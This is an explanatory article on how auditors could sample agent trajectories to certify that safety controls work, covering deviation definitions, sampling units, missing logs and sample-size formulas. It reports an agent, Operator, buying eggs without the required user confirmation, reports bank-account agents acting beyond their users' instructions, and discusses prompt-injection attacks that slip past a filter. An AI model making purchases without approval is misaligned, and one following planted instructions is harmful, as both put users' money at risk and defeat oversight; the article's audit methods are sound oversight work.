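# How many agent trajectories must be sampled to certify that a safety control works

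## What it means to certify a control on an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, using software tools to look up records, send messages or move money. Companies that run agents put safeguards around them, and some are starting to ask independent auditors to confirm that a safeguard worked over a quarter or a year. The auditor's written conclusion is called an attestation. The auditor has usually read only a fraction of what the agent did, so the attestation's value depends on how strong a conclusion that fraction can support.

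Suppose a company holds customers' money and uses an agent to answer their requests. The agent can read an account, change an address, explain a fee and prepare a transfer. The most important rule is that no money leaves an account until a person has approved that transfer. In one quarter, the agent completes 200,000 runs, and 20,000 of them reach the point of a transfer. The company wants to tell its customers that the rule held all quarter.

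The figures are invented, but a similar failure has happened. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. In a piece that the NZ Herald also ran, he wrote that he walked away from his computer and a few minutes later got a purchase alert from his credit card app. Operator had bought the eggs, for $31.43 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, although OpenAI's rule required the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", but an auditor would want to know how often this happens.

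*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News, 2026) reports that by October 2026 banks had detected customers' personal agents active inside their accounts. In *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, Bonk (2026) reports that sources at several banks described agents acting independently of their users' instructions. Because these agents belonged to customers, controlling them is a different problem from a company controlling its own agent, though the same money is at stake.

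### Trajectories and runtime controls

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, from the task to the last action. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, write it as a sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, …, a_T−1, s_T), where each s is a state of the computer and each a is an action. A task is the starting state plus the user's instruction. In the transfer case, s₀ is the state of the account system when the customer's message arrives, a₀ might be a balance lookup, and a call to the transfer tool may come near the end. An auditor also needs the record to show whether a request for approval went out, who answered it and when.

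A runtime control is a safeguard that acts while the agent runs, such as a permission rule, a filter on inputs or outputs, a monitor, or a required human approval. In the transfer case, the payment software could enforce the approval rule by making the transfer tool return an error unless an approval record exists. The rule could also be written into the agent's instructions, in which case it works only if the model asks for approval. OpenAI's statement to Fowler suggests that Operator's confirmations depended at least partly on the model, since the company promised better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user. The two arrangements look the same in a policy document, but certifying them requires quite different evidence.

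### Why one run proves little

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, points out that commercial models still give varying answers at that setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the causes of this variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and a server's load from other users can change how it groups the work. A small numerical difference can change one token, which can change an action,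 and after that the two runs may have little in common.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. They gave an agent built on GPT-5 a benchmark of desktop computer tasks and ran each task ten times. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. They then tested three smaller models with the temperature set to zero and the effect of server load removed. Two became more reliable and one less so, but none was fully consistent. One of the improved models succeeded on 29% of single runs but solved only about 20% of tasks three times out of three. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks solved on all three runs fell from 61% to 56% when the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen.

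Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and outcomes still varied from run to run. One of their two benchmarks simulates a customer-service desk that handles refunds and bookings, which is close to the transfer case, although they used only 26 of its tasks. The most common violation there was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models committed far fewer violations than the older ones, and severe violations were rare. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but take them in a different order, which the researchers note complicates compliance auditing. An auditor can't check each run line by line against a single correct one.

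Most of these figures measure success at tasks, and a permission check in the payment software may hold perfectly even when the agent behind it fails its task. The 36% therefore doesn't measure the rate of unapproved transfers. The figures are still evidence against the simplest kind of certification, in which someone runs the agent once on a tricky request, watches it ask for approval and signs off. An agent that skips approval on one run in a thousand would pass that test 999 times in a thousand.

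### Good design and good operation

Auditors assess whether a control is well designed separately from whether it works in practice. *AS 2201*, a standard on controls over financial reporting, defines both tests. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, a control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when competent, authorised people operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it works as designed.

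Auditors usually test a control's design with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from its origin to the company's books and ask at each step what could go wrong. For the agent, the auditor would follow one transfer request from the customer's message through the tool call and the approval queue to the ledger. The auditor might find that the refund tool also moves money and that no approval rule covers it. That would be a design flaw even if 20,000 other transfers had been properly approved.

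Showing that a control operates requires evidence from its actual use. The PCAOB ranks the methods of gathering this evidence by how much they ordinarily yield, from least to most: asking people, observing, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough on its own. For the agent's trajectories, inspection means checking that an approval precedes each transfer. Performing the control again might mean independently checking that the approver had the authority to approve that amount.

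A control can pass this test even if it sometimes fails. The PCAOB notes that an individual control "does not necessarily have to operate without any deviation" to count as effective. A deviation is any occasion when the control should have acted but did not act as prescribed. The deviation rate is the number of deviations divided by a stated total, which could be the number of transfers or of whole runs. The rate depends on which total is used.

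Because fully automated controls don't generally break down through human failure, an auditor may test one once and, in later years, confirm only that it has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. An approval check in the payment software might qualify. A rule in the model's instructions is also automated, but it is a poor candidate because an unchanged model can behave differently on the same input, so confirming that nothing has changed doesn't show that the control still works. Ordinary code can also become ineffective without changing. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file holds only positive amounts, which stops being effective once negative ones appear.

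The same distinction separates the two types of SOC 2 report that service companies show their customers. SOC 2 reports, described in *System and Organization Controls* by the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, cover controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they operated effectively throughout a period, which Deloitte puts at six to twelve months. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls worked, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests and their results.

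The company's customers would learn from a Type 1 report dated June 30 that the approval rule made sense on that date, but not whether it stopped anything in May. The PCAOB says that a report without tests of controls provides no evidence that the controls operated effectively. Under the Australian standard-setter's guidance, the AUASB's *Types of Reports*, an auditor can't use a Type 1 report to reduce detailed testing. A claim that the rule held all quarter therefore requires a Type 2 report.

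### Why auditors sample

Reading 200,000 trajectories at ten minutes each would take one person about 33,000 hours, or nearly seventeen working years. Audit sampling avoids the need to read them all. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, whose provisions date from 1983, defines it as applying an audit procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in a class to evaluate some characteristic of the class. Whether the resulting uncertainty is acceptable depends on the cost of examining everything and the harm a wrong conclusion would do. If these factors do not justify any uncertainty, the auditor's only alternative under the standard is to examine all of the data.

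Software can answer some questions without a sample. A script can match all 20,000 transfers to approval records, and if a match settles the matter, the company should just run the script. But a match won't always settle it. The approver may have seen the wrong amount, or the agent may have split one payment into several to stay under a threshold. Somebody has to read those trajectories carefully, or trust another model to do it. Financial auditors have had data analytics for years and still sample, as the UK's Financial Reporting Council found when it reviewed seven large audit firms for its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*.

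Sampling risk is the possibility that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one they would have reached by applying the same test to every item. It falls as the sample grows. The PCAOB names two such errors in tests of controls. "Assessing control risk too low" means trusting a control too much, which makes the audit less likely to catch a real problem. "Assessing control risk too high" means trusting it too little, which mainly creates extra work for the auditor.

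Nonsampling risk covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, and it would remain even if the auditor examined every item. One source is a procedure that can't find what the auditor is looking for. In the PCAOB's example, confirming the receivables a company has recorded will not reveal the ones it left out. The agent's auditor could make the same mistake by drawing the sample from the approval queue, which doesn't include transfers that bypassed approval. Another source is a reader who looks at a deviation and fails to recognise it.

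The PCAOB considers that good planning, supervision and firm management can make nonsampling risk negligible. (An amended version of the paragraph that says this takes effect on December 15, 2026.) That view may be fair for invoices, but it seems optimistic for trajectories that run to hundreds of steps, and a larger sample does not reduce nonsampling risk.

The PCAOB allows auditors to choose samples either statistically or by judgement. Only statistical sampling, which uses random selection and probability theory, quantifies sampling risk, so a company that wants to publish a rate needs to use it.

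### From bullets to trajectories

Factories had worked out much of the mathematics decades earlier. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method from the late 1920s and published their tables in 1940. According to Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*, the work at Bell also produced the terms "consumer's risk" and "producer's risk", which correspond closely to the auditor's two errors. The US military applied the method to bullets during the Second World War. As the US standards institute NIST explains in *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, duds could have reached the battlefield. Military standards then spread the sampling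 plans across industry. NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality.

For the agent, the lot is the quarter's trajectories. The comparison with a factory lot is imperfect. Reading a trajectory doesn't use it up, unlike test-firing a bullet, so only cost limits how many the auditor can read. Rejecting the agent's lot also comes too late to stop the money from moving, because the quarter is already over, whereas a factory can hold a rejected lot in the warehouse.

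In the PCAOB's one worked illustration of a test of controls, the auditor sets the tolerable rate at 5%. This is the highest deviation rate at which the control would still be acceptable. If a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. In the transfer case, a 5% rate would mean that 1,000 of the 20,000 transfers lacked approval. An auditor of financial statements can often accept such a rate, because a payment that lacks evidence of approval may still be proper, and because the auditor also relies on other tests. A company that fears even a single emptied account can't accept it. The company needs to know which deviation rates a sample of practical size can rule out, and what other evidence there could be about an event so rare that the sample would probably miss it and so harmful that one occurrence in the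 quarter is too many.

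## What counts as a trial and what counts as a deviation

A deviation rate is the fraction of trials in which the control fails. Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to decide which occasions count as trials and which trials count as failures. Two auditors who decide differently can report rates from the same logs that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Population and sampling unit

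The population is all the items that the auditor's conclusion covers. Auditors of US federal agencies use the GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), under which defining the population includes describing the items and the source of the list, setting the period, and testing whether the list is complete and valid.

Choosing the period to sample takes more care with an agent than with invoices, because the control may not stay the same for a whole quarter. COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, says in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) that models, prompts and retrieved data can all change frequently. Suppose the company rewrites the agent's instructions on May 10 and the vendor updates the model on June 2. Any control that depends on both has three versions in that quarter. Under the AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), an auditor who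 finds such a change can draw one sample across the period or a separate sample for each version, depending on the conclusion they need. A single sample supports a conclusion about the control's average performance over the quarter, which could hide poor performance in the three weeks between the two changes.

The PCAOB lets an auditor whose opinion concerns a single date skip testing a superseded control, provided the new one has run long enough to test. A company that says its rule held all quarter can't use that exemption. Similarly, the GAO lets auditors treat an agency's offices as one population if their controls belong to one overall system. One factor is whether local staff can make significant changes to the controls. The same test would suit a company that runs its agent in a phone app and a call centre with different instructions in each.

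The sampling unit is the item the auditor selects, and it should fit the control. In the AICPA's example, if a payment voucher needs one signature, the unit can be the voucher. If the voucher pays several invoices and each needs its own authorisation, the unit can be the line for each invoice. With an agent, the auditor could select whole trajectories, single tool calls (requests from the agent to another piece of software) or demands. A demand is an occasion on which the control should act. For the approval rule, each transfer is a demand.

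The table assumes that the agent makes 15 tool calls per run and that each of the 20,000 runs with a transfer contains only one.

| Unit | Number in the quarter | What a 1% failure rate would mean | 200 unapproved transfers as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 200,000 | 2,000 unapproved transfers | 0.1% |
| Tool call | 3,000,000 | 30,000 unapproved transfers, more than the total number of transfers | 0.007% |
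| Demand | 20,000 | 200 unapproved transfers | 1% |

The control performs identically in all three rows of the last column. The rate per tool call is lower because it also counts balance lookups and address changes, which nobody expected the approval rule to act on.

Counting only calls to the transfer tool removes most of that dilution but creates another problem, because agents retry. Suppose the approval check wrongly passes 1% of unapproved calls, independently each time, and the agent tries up to ten times. The chance that an unapproved transfer eventually goes through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. An auditor who reports only the 1% failure rate per call would understate that risk nearly tenfold.

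A whole trajectory is too coarse a unit when one run contains many demands on the control. If an agent pays forty invoices in a run, counting by trajectory gives one deviation whether one payment or all forty lacked approval. The auditor also has to check all forty payments. A trajectory is still the natural unit for some controls, such as a cap on the total amount an agent may move in one run.

The records may restrict the choice. The AICPA warns that some filing systems let an auditor trace a voucher back to its purchase order but not the other way round. If the company's ledger doesn't record which run caused each transfer, an auditor who selects a transfer may be unable to find its trajectory.

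### One rule, several controls

The company may both write the approval rule into the agent's instructions and enforce it in the payment software. If the agent asks for approval on 19,900 of 20,000 transfers, the software check has to stop only the other 100. If it lets 20 of those through, the rule as a whole has failed on 0.1% of all transfers, but the software check has failed on 20% of the transfers it had to stop.

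Both rates are correct. When only a combination of controls affects a risk, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat the combination as a single procedure, which here gives a rate of 0.1%. Customers care about that figure, but it depends heavily on how often the agent fails to ask for approval. If a model update makes the agent fail to ask ten times as often, 1,000 unapproved attempts reach the check, 200 get through, and the combined rate rises to 1% with no change in the payment software. An auditor who has measured only the combined rate would have no warning of this increase.

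### Defining a deviation

The AICPA wants auditors to define a deviation literally, by the steps the company prescribed. If the procedure is to stamp each paid invoice "Paid", then a paid invoice without the stamp is a deviation. "Lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents" is not an acceptable definition, because the company never prescribed "effective cancellation". For the transfer rule, a usable definition would be that money left an account without prior approval of that payee and amount by someone authorized to give it. Defining a deviation as "the agent handled the payment unsafely" would let each reader apply a different standard.

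The auditor may also require less than the company does. If the company requires four approvals on a purchase order but the auditor considers one sufficient, the auditor need not count the absence of the other three as a deviation.

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change because generative AI is probabilistic. It expects organisations to rely less on a single pass or fail and more on tolerance ranges across several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and bias. That may suit an agent that summarises contracts, where quality comes in degrees. An auditor who wants to count failures still needs a yes or no on each item, which is easy to state for an unapproved transfer.

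A control can fail to stop a run it should stop, or stop one it should allow. Suppose the company also uses a language model to filter everything the agent reads. The filter should stop a run when an email or document contains instructions that an outsider planted to make the agent move money, an attack called prompt injection. In the quarter, 400 of the 200,000 runs contain such text. The filter misses 20 of them and blocks 1,996 harmless runs.

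A missed demand is a failure to act when the control should have acted, which happened in 20 of 400 cases, or 5%. An unnecessary block is an action without a demand, which happened in 1,996 of the 199,600 harmless runs, or 1%. Adding the two kinds of error together is misleading, because the filter made the right decision on 99.0% of all runs, while a switched-off filter would have been right on 99.8%. Unnecessary blocks delay customers and may deserve a claim of their own, but a claim that the filter stops planted instructions concerns only missed demands.

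### Deviations and harms

The filter's 20 misses may not have caused any harm. The agent may have ignored the planted text, or a person may have refused the transfer. The PCAOB similarly notes that in accounting, a deviation leads to a misstatement only when both occur in the same transaction, so misstatements ordinarily occur at a lower rate than deviations.

That reasoning is weaker when somebody is trying to cause the harm. A clerk who forgets a signature probably forgets it on ordinary invoices, but an attacker who finds wording that gets past the filter will use it to steal. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to look at the cause of each deviation, and expects a deliberate irregularity to prompt a broader inquiry than an error.

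Harm can also occur without a deviation. If a hurried employee approves a thief's transfer, the money is lost even though the rule operated as written, so the flaw is in the control's design. If the agent attempts an unapproved transfer and the software refuses it, the control has worked despite the agent's misbehavior. The auditor should record the attempt but not count it as a deviation.

### A clean sample with no demands in it

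Suppose an auditor tests the filter on 300 trajectories drawn at random from the quarter's 200,000. Planted instructions appear in 0.2% of trajectories, so the sample contains an average of 300 × 0.002 = 0.6 trajectories that test the filter. The chance that it contains none is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%.

So more often than not, the auditor reads 300 trajectories without seeing an occasion when the filter should have acted. Such a sample would look just as clean if the filter had been off all quarter. A filter that missed half of such occasions would still produce a clean sample about 74% of the time.

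Finding no failures in 300 runs supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of trajectories contain a planted instruction that the filter missed. But only 0.2% of trajectories contain a planted instruction at all, so the claim would be true even if the filter caught none of them. Customers who read "we reviewed 300 runs and found no failures" would therefore learn almost nothing about the control, although the sentence is accurate.

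Auditors have a rule that prevents this mistake. They replace any selected item to which the test doesn't apply. The AICPA's example is a telephone bill selected in a test for receiving reports, which telephone bills aren't expected to have. The GAO's example is a voided check in a test of payment approvals. A trajectory without a demand is the same kind of item, and counting it as a success would be wrong because it gives no evidence that the control works.

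Before replacing an item, the auditor must confirm that it is inapplicable and not an unrecognized deviation. For the filter, this means reading the trajectory closely enough to establish that it contained no planted text. Replacement is therefore correct but very slow here. Collecting 60 demands this way would take about 30,000 trajectories, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Sampling 60 from a list of demands would take ten hours.

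### Where the list of demands comes from

For the approval rule, such a list exists. Every transfer leaves an entry in the ledger whether or not anyone approved it, and neither the agent nor the approval software decides what the ledger contains. (Transfers that the software refused won't be there, but those are not deviations.)

The filter has no equivalent. Its record of blocked runs can't serve as a full list of demands, because a run is recorded only if the filter acted. The record has 2,376 entries, of which 380 are real demands and 1,996 are harmless runs. An auditor could read all of them without finding any of the 20 demands the filter missed.

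An auditor makes the same mistake by confirming recorded receivables to find unrecorded ones. The PCAOB's remedy is to select from a source that includes the omitted items. The auditor can sample later cash payments to find purchases that a company left out of its accounts, or shipping documents to find goods that it shipped but never billed. The AICPA adds that a conclusion applies only to the physical source of the sample. If someone has removed vouchers from a filing cabinet, a sample from the cabinet supports a conclusion only about the vouchers still in it.

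Nobody keeps an independent record of prompt injections, but the auditor can look for a broader group of runs that ought to contain the demands, using a criterion that doesn't depend on the filter. Suppose the agent opened an attachment or link from outside the company in 8,000 runs. If all 400 planted instructions arrived that way, 5% of this group contains a demand, and a random sample of 300 would include about 15. That is still a small number, but it is 25 times as many as a sample of the same size from all the runs would be expected to include.

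The assumption needs checking, since an attacker could also put instructions in the customer's message or a payment reference. If the auditor reads 300 of the other 192,000 runs and finds no planted text, those runs could still contain up to about 1,900 demands at 95% confidence, nearly five times the 400 in the group the auditor chose. In practice the auditor wouldn't know the 400 either, so both the numerator and the denominator of the filter's miss rate would be uncertain. The company can plant demands itself to know how many there are, but these may not resemble an attacker's.

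### Missing and truncated logs

An auditor may find that a log is missing or ends too soon. COSO's list of what a company should keep for investigations and audits includes prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, parameters and the plugins used. A log that stores the conversation but omits the tool results may look complete without showing whether a transfer went through.

When an auditor can't examine a selected item, the PCAOB, the AICPA and the GAO all say, in essence, to try another suitable procedure and, if none works, ordinarily to count the item as a deviation. If a trajectory breaks off after step 80, the ledger and the approval queue might still show that a person approved the transfer in time. There may be no other way to check the filter, because its verdict may appear only in the missing part of the log.

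How the auditor treats items that can't be examined can decide the result. Suppose that in a sample of 60 transfers the auditor finds no unapproved ones but can't examine three. Leaving those three out gives no deviations in 57. Counting them as deviations gives three in 60, and in the PCAOB's illustration two are already too many to conclude that the deviation rate is within a tolerable 5%. Replacing the three with readable trajectories would also be wrong, since replacement is for items to which the test doesn't apply.

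A lost log counts as a deviation partly because logs don't necessarily go missing at random. A crash or timeout that cuts off the record may also have interrupted the approval check. In addition, a company that could drop unreadable runs from its sample would have little reason to repair its logging. Including lost logs probably overstates how often the control failed, since a lost log isn't evidence that money moved without approval. The auditor can report the unreadable items separately, so that customers can see how much of the rate they account for. The GAO also tells auditors to consider whether the reason for a missing record affects their assessment of fraud.

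Runs that left no log are a harder problem, because the auditor can't select them. The AICPA's remedy is to draw the sample from a source that has been reconciled with an independent record, such as a voucher register checked against the bank. For an agent, the independent record might be the model provider's bill. If the bill shows 203,000 sessions and the company's log has 200,000, the auditor needs an explanation for the missing 3,000 before sampling the rest. Gaps in run numbers also need an explanation. A missing number may belong to a run that never started, but the auditor should verify this.

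How an agent connects to a system affects where its runs are recorded. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the accounting firm's guidance on auditing the technology controls around AI, distinguishes agents built into a company's business software from external agents that work through its user interface and from "headless" ones that connect directly to other programs. An agent that works through the user interface under an employee's account could appear in the logs as that employee, in which case a population built by searching for the agent's name would omit those runs.

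### Testing an automated control once

Auditors often test an automated control on a single item, or on one item for each kind of case, and call this a "test of one". The argument for it differs from the argument for a sample of 60. Software that follows a fixed rule repeats the same decision, so a second identical trial adds nothing, whereas a person who approves invoices makes a fresh decision each time, which makes each invoice a new trial. The AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021) also cites as an advantage of automated controls that they are harder to bypass, ignore or override than manual ones.

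The PCAOB uses the same reasoning to let auditors skip retesting an unchanged automated control every year, which it calls benchmarking, though it doesn't prescribe a sample of one. Benchmarking suits a control better when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and a reliable report shows the date of each program version in use. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval for repeating the original test. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes three years as generally appropriate and notes that high-risk areas such as revenue may not qualify for benchmarking.

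The payment software's permission rule, for example, refuses a transfer unless an approval record matches its payee and amount. The auditor can list the cases the code distinguishes: no record, a record for a smaller amount, a record for a different payee, an approver without authority, and a valid approval. Five tests cover them. If the configuration stays the same, the auditor learns more about the quarter's 20,000 transfers from these five tests than from a random sample of 60, because most of the sample would probably be valid approvals.

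The argument depends on that "if". The PCAOB points out that an automated control may rely on tables and parameters outside the program, such as the table of rates used in an interest calculation. The permission rule relies on a list of authorised approvers, and adding one wrong name to the list defeats the rule without changing the code. The auditor also needs a reliable record of every change, because if an engineer turned the rule off for two hours in May and then restored it, the configurations at the start and end of the quarter would match. Each new version of the configuration needs its own tests.

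This argument doesn't apply to the model-based filter, even if nobody changes the filter. Its code has no short list of cases to test. An attacker can phrase a planted instruction in endless ways, and the filter can be right about one phrasing and wrong about the next. The AUASB recommends automation for errors that a company can anticipate or predict, but a company can't anticipate or predict an attacker's wording. The filter may also give different answers to the same text, as language models can even at temperature zero. With a miss rate of 5%, it would pass a test of one 95% of the time and a test of five about 77% of the time.

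The company also can't easily show that the filter has stayed the same. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. Customers can't alter a model that the vendor hosts either, but the vendor can, and COSO warns that such changes sometimes come without visible notice. *From Sample-Based Testing to Continuous Assurance*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, recommends tracking model versions because an upgrade can shift the results of a reconciliation overnight. Deloitte (2026) calls the move from rule-based technology to models with variable outcomes a fundamental shift in mindset for auditors.

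Many controls combine the two types. COSO describes an agent that matches accounting entries and posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a set threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. The comparison with the threshold is ordinary code, and an auditor could test it once above the threshold and once below. The confidence score comes from a model, so a single test can't show how often a wrong match scores high enough to post. COSO's example therefore requires several people to approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of the agent's postings afterward to confirm that they are still accurate.

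## How many trajectories a stated deviation rate requires

Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 5% of the quarter's 20,000 transfers lacked approval. The auditor can pick transfers at random from the ledger and read the trajectory behind each one. The simplest plan is a zero-failure sample, in which the auditor accepts the control only if every sampled transfer had proper approval. The sample has to be large enough that a control with a 5% deviation rate would probably fail.

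### The zero-failure sample

If the true deviation rate is p, a transfer picked at random has proper approval with probability 1 − p, and n independently picked transfers all have it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 5%, the chance that every sampled transfer has proper approval is about 60% for ten transfers, 21% for thirty, and 4.8% for fifty-nine. Runs of one agent may not be independent, which usually raises the number needed.

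Before sampling, the auditor chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of passing a control whose rate is at or above the tolerable rate. The confidence level is 1 − α. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α and p both at 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. A control with a deviation rate above 5% would pass less often than one at exactly 5%, so the auditor only has to plan for 5%.

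At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/p for small p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. This is the rule of three. Doctors usually credit it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. For example, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can exclude only a risk above about 3%.

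The table gives the exact number of clean items needed. Its last column converts each rate into unapproved transfers among the quarter's 20,000.

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | Unapproved transfers at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 20 |
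| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 0.02 |

Raising the confidence level requires fewer extra trajectories than lowering the tolerable deviation rate. Moving from 90% to 99% confidence cuts the chance of wrongly accepting a control tenfold but only doubles the sample, while cutting the tolerable rate tenfold multiplies the sample by ten.

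The same formula can be rearranged to give the upper bound, the highest deviation rate that a clean sample of n trajectories does not rule out, which is 1 − α^(1/n). McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from the AICPA's sampling guide, gives a bound of 11.3% for 25 clean items, 4.9% for 60 and 1.0% for 300. Even if two companies have equally good controls, one that reads 30 trajectories and finds no deviations can claim only a rate below about 10%, while one that reads 3,000 and finds none can claim a rate below 0.1%.

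### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the sampling procedure. If auditors used the 59-item plan on many controls that each failed 5% of the time, they would wrongly accept about one in twenty. People often misread the 95% as the chance that a control that passed is good. The FRC's review of audit firms defines confidence this way, as the probability an auditor must have that a balance is not materially misstated.

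The share of accepted controls that are bad can depend heavily on how many were bad before testing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies have a control that fails on 5% of demands, and the other 100 have a perfect one. If auditors sample 59 demands per company and accept every control with no failures in its sample, about 44 of the bad controls pass along with all 100 perfect ones, so roughly 30% of the accepted controls are bad. If the proportions were reversed, about 5 of 905 accepted controls would be bad, at the same sample size and confidence level.

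To state the probability that this particular control is good, the auditor needs a prior, which is a judgement made before sampling about how likely each possible rate is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to express ignorance can conflict with each other. After 60 clean items, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.8%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, that limit is about 3.1%. The researchers favour a prior built from real information because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For the transfer rule, that information could include samples from earlier quarters, although these lose much of their value if the company has since changed the model.

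The paper also warns against using a cautious upper bound in later calculations. If the company treated 4.9% as its actual failure rate, it would plan for 980 unapproved transfers a quarter even though its sample contained none.

### When the sample contains a deviation

Suppose the auditor reads 60 transfers and finds that one lacked approval. The PCAOB calls the rate in the sample, here 1.7%, the best estimate of the rate in the population. The auditor still needs an upper bound on the population rate, but the zero-failure formula doesn't apply once the sample contains a failure.

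The textbook interval for a proportion, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, is a poor substitute. When no deviations are observed, the interval contains only zero, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that approximate methods can't be applied in that case. They are also unreliable when deviations are rare.

The Clopper-Pearson bound avoids the approximation. For k deviations in n items, it is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer deviations is exactly α. With one deviation in 60, the auditor solves

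(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of no deviations and the second is the chance of exactly one. The answer is about 7.7%. At that rate, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations 0.8% of the time and exactly one about 4.2% of the time, which adds up to 5%. When k is zero, the second term disappears and the equation becomes the zero-failure formula.

One deviation in 60 raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. In the PCAOB's illustration, the tolerable rate is 5%, and the auditor judges whether to accept a control with exactly one deviation in 60. Even at 90% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson bound for one deviation is above 5% (McGraw Hill gives 6.4%), so an auditor who accepts the control must be relying on something other than the sample.

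An auditor who expects occasional deviations can plan for them by taking a larger sample. At 95% confidence, allowing one deviation raises the sample from 59 to 93 trajectories for a tolerable rate of 5%, and from 299 to 473 for a rate of 1%. A sample that allows no deviations is the smallest that can support a given claim, but it rejects many controls whose true deviation rate is tolerable.

### The sizes auditors use

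Auditors of financial statements mostly work in the top two rows of the table. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more when the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence, such as interviews and observation. The PCAOB gives 5% to 10% as an example of a low risk of trusting the control too much.

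The GAO prints sample sizes for controls that operate more often than weekly, all at 90% confidence.

| Sample size | Deviations accepted at a 5% tolerable rate | Deviations accepted at a 10% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |
| 132 | 3 | 8 |
| 158 | 4 | 10 |

The auditor uses the 5% column to choose the sample size. For controls over financial reporting, the 10% column is a fallback. If an auditor who expected to rely heavily on a control finds one deviation in 45, the control misses the 5% standard but meets the 10% one, and the auditor may rely on it less. If there are two deviations in 45, the GAO tells the auditor to conclude that the control isn't working.

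For tests of whether an agency complied with a law, the GAO gives minimum samples of 32 at 80% confidence and 58 at 95%, again for a 5% rate. The formula gives 32 and 59. The difference hardly matters, because a control that fails 5% of the time would pass a 58-item test 5.1% of the time. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, sets slightly higher minimums. For a 5% rate, it requires 50 items at 90% confidence and 65 at 95%. For a 10% rate, it requires 25 and 35.

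Private firms' figures are in a similar range. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large firms. Most of those that gave figures tested controls at 90% to 95% confidence, planned for no deviations and tolerated rates between 5% and 10%. Those inputs imply samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm sometimes went as low as 60% confidence with a 10% rate, for which the formula requires only nine items with no deviations.

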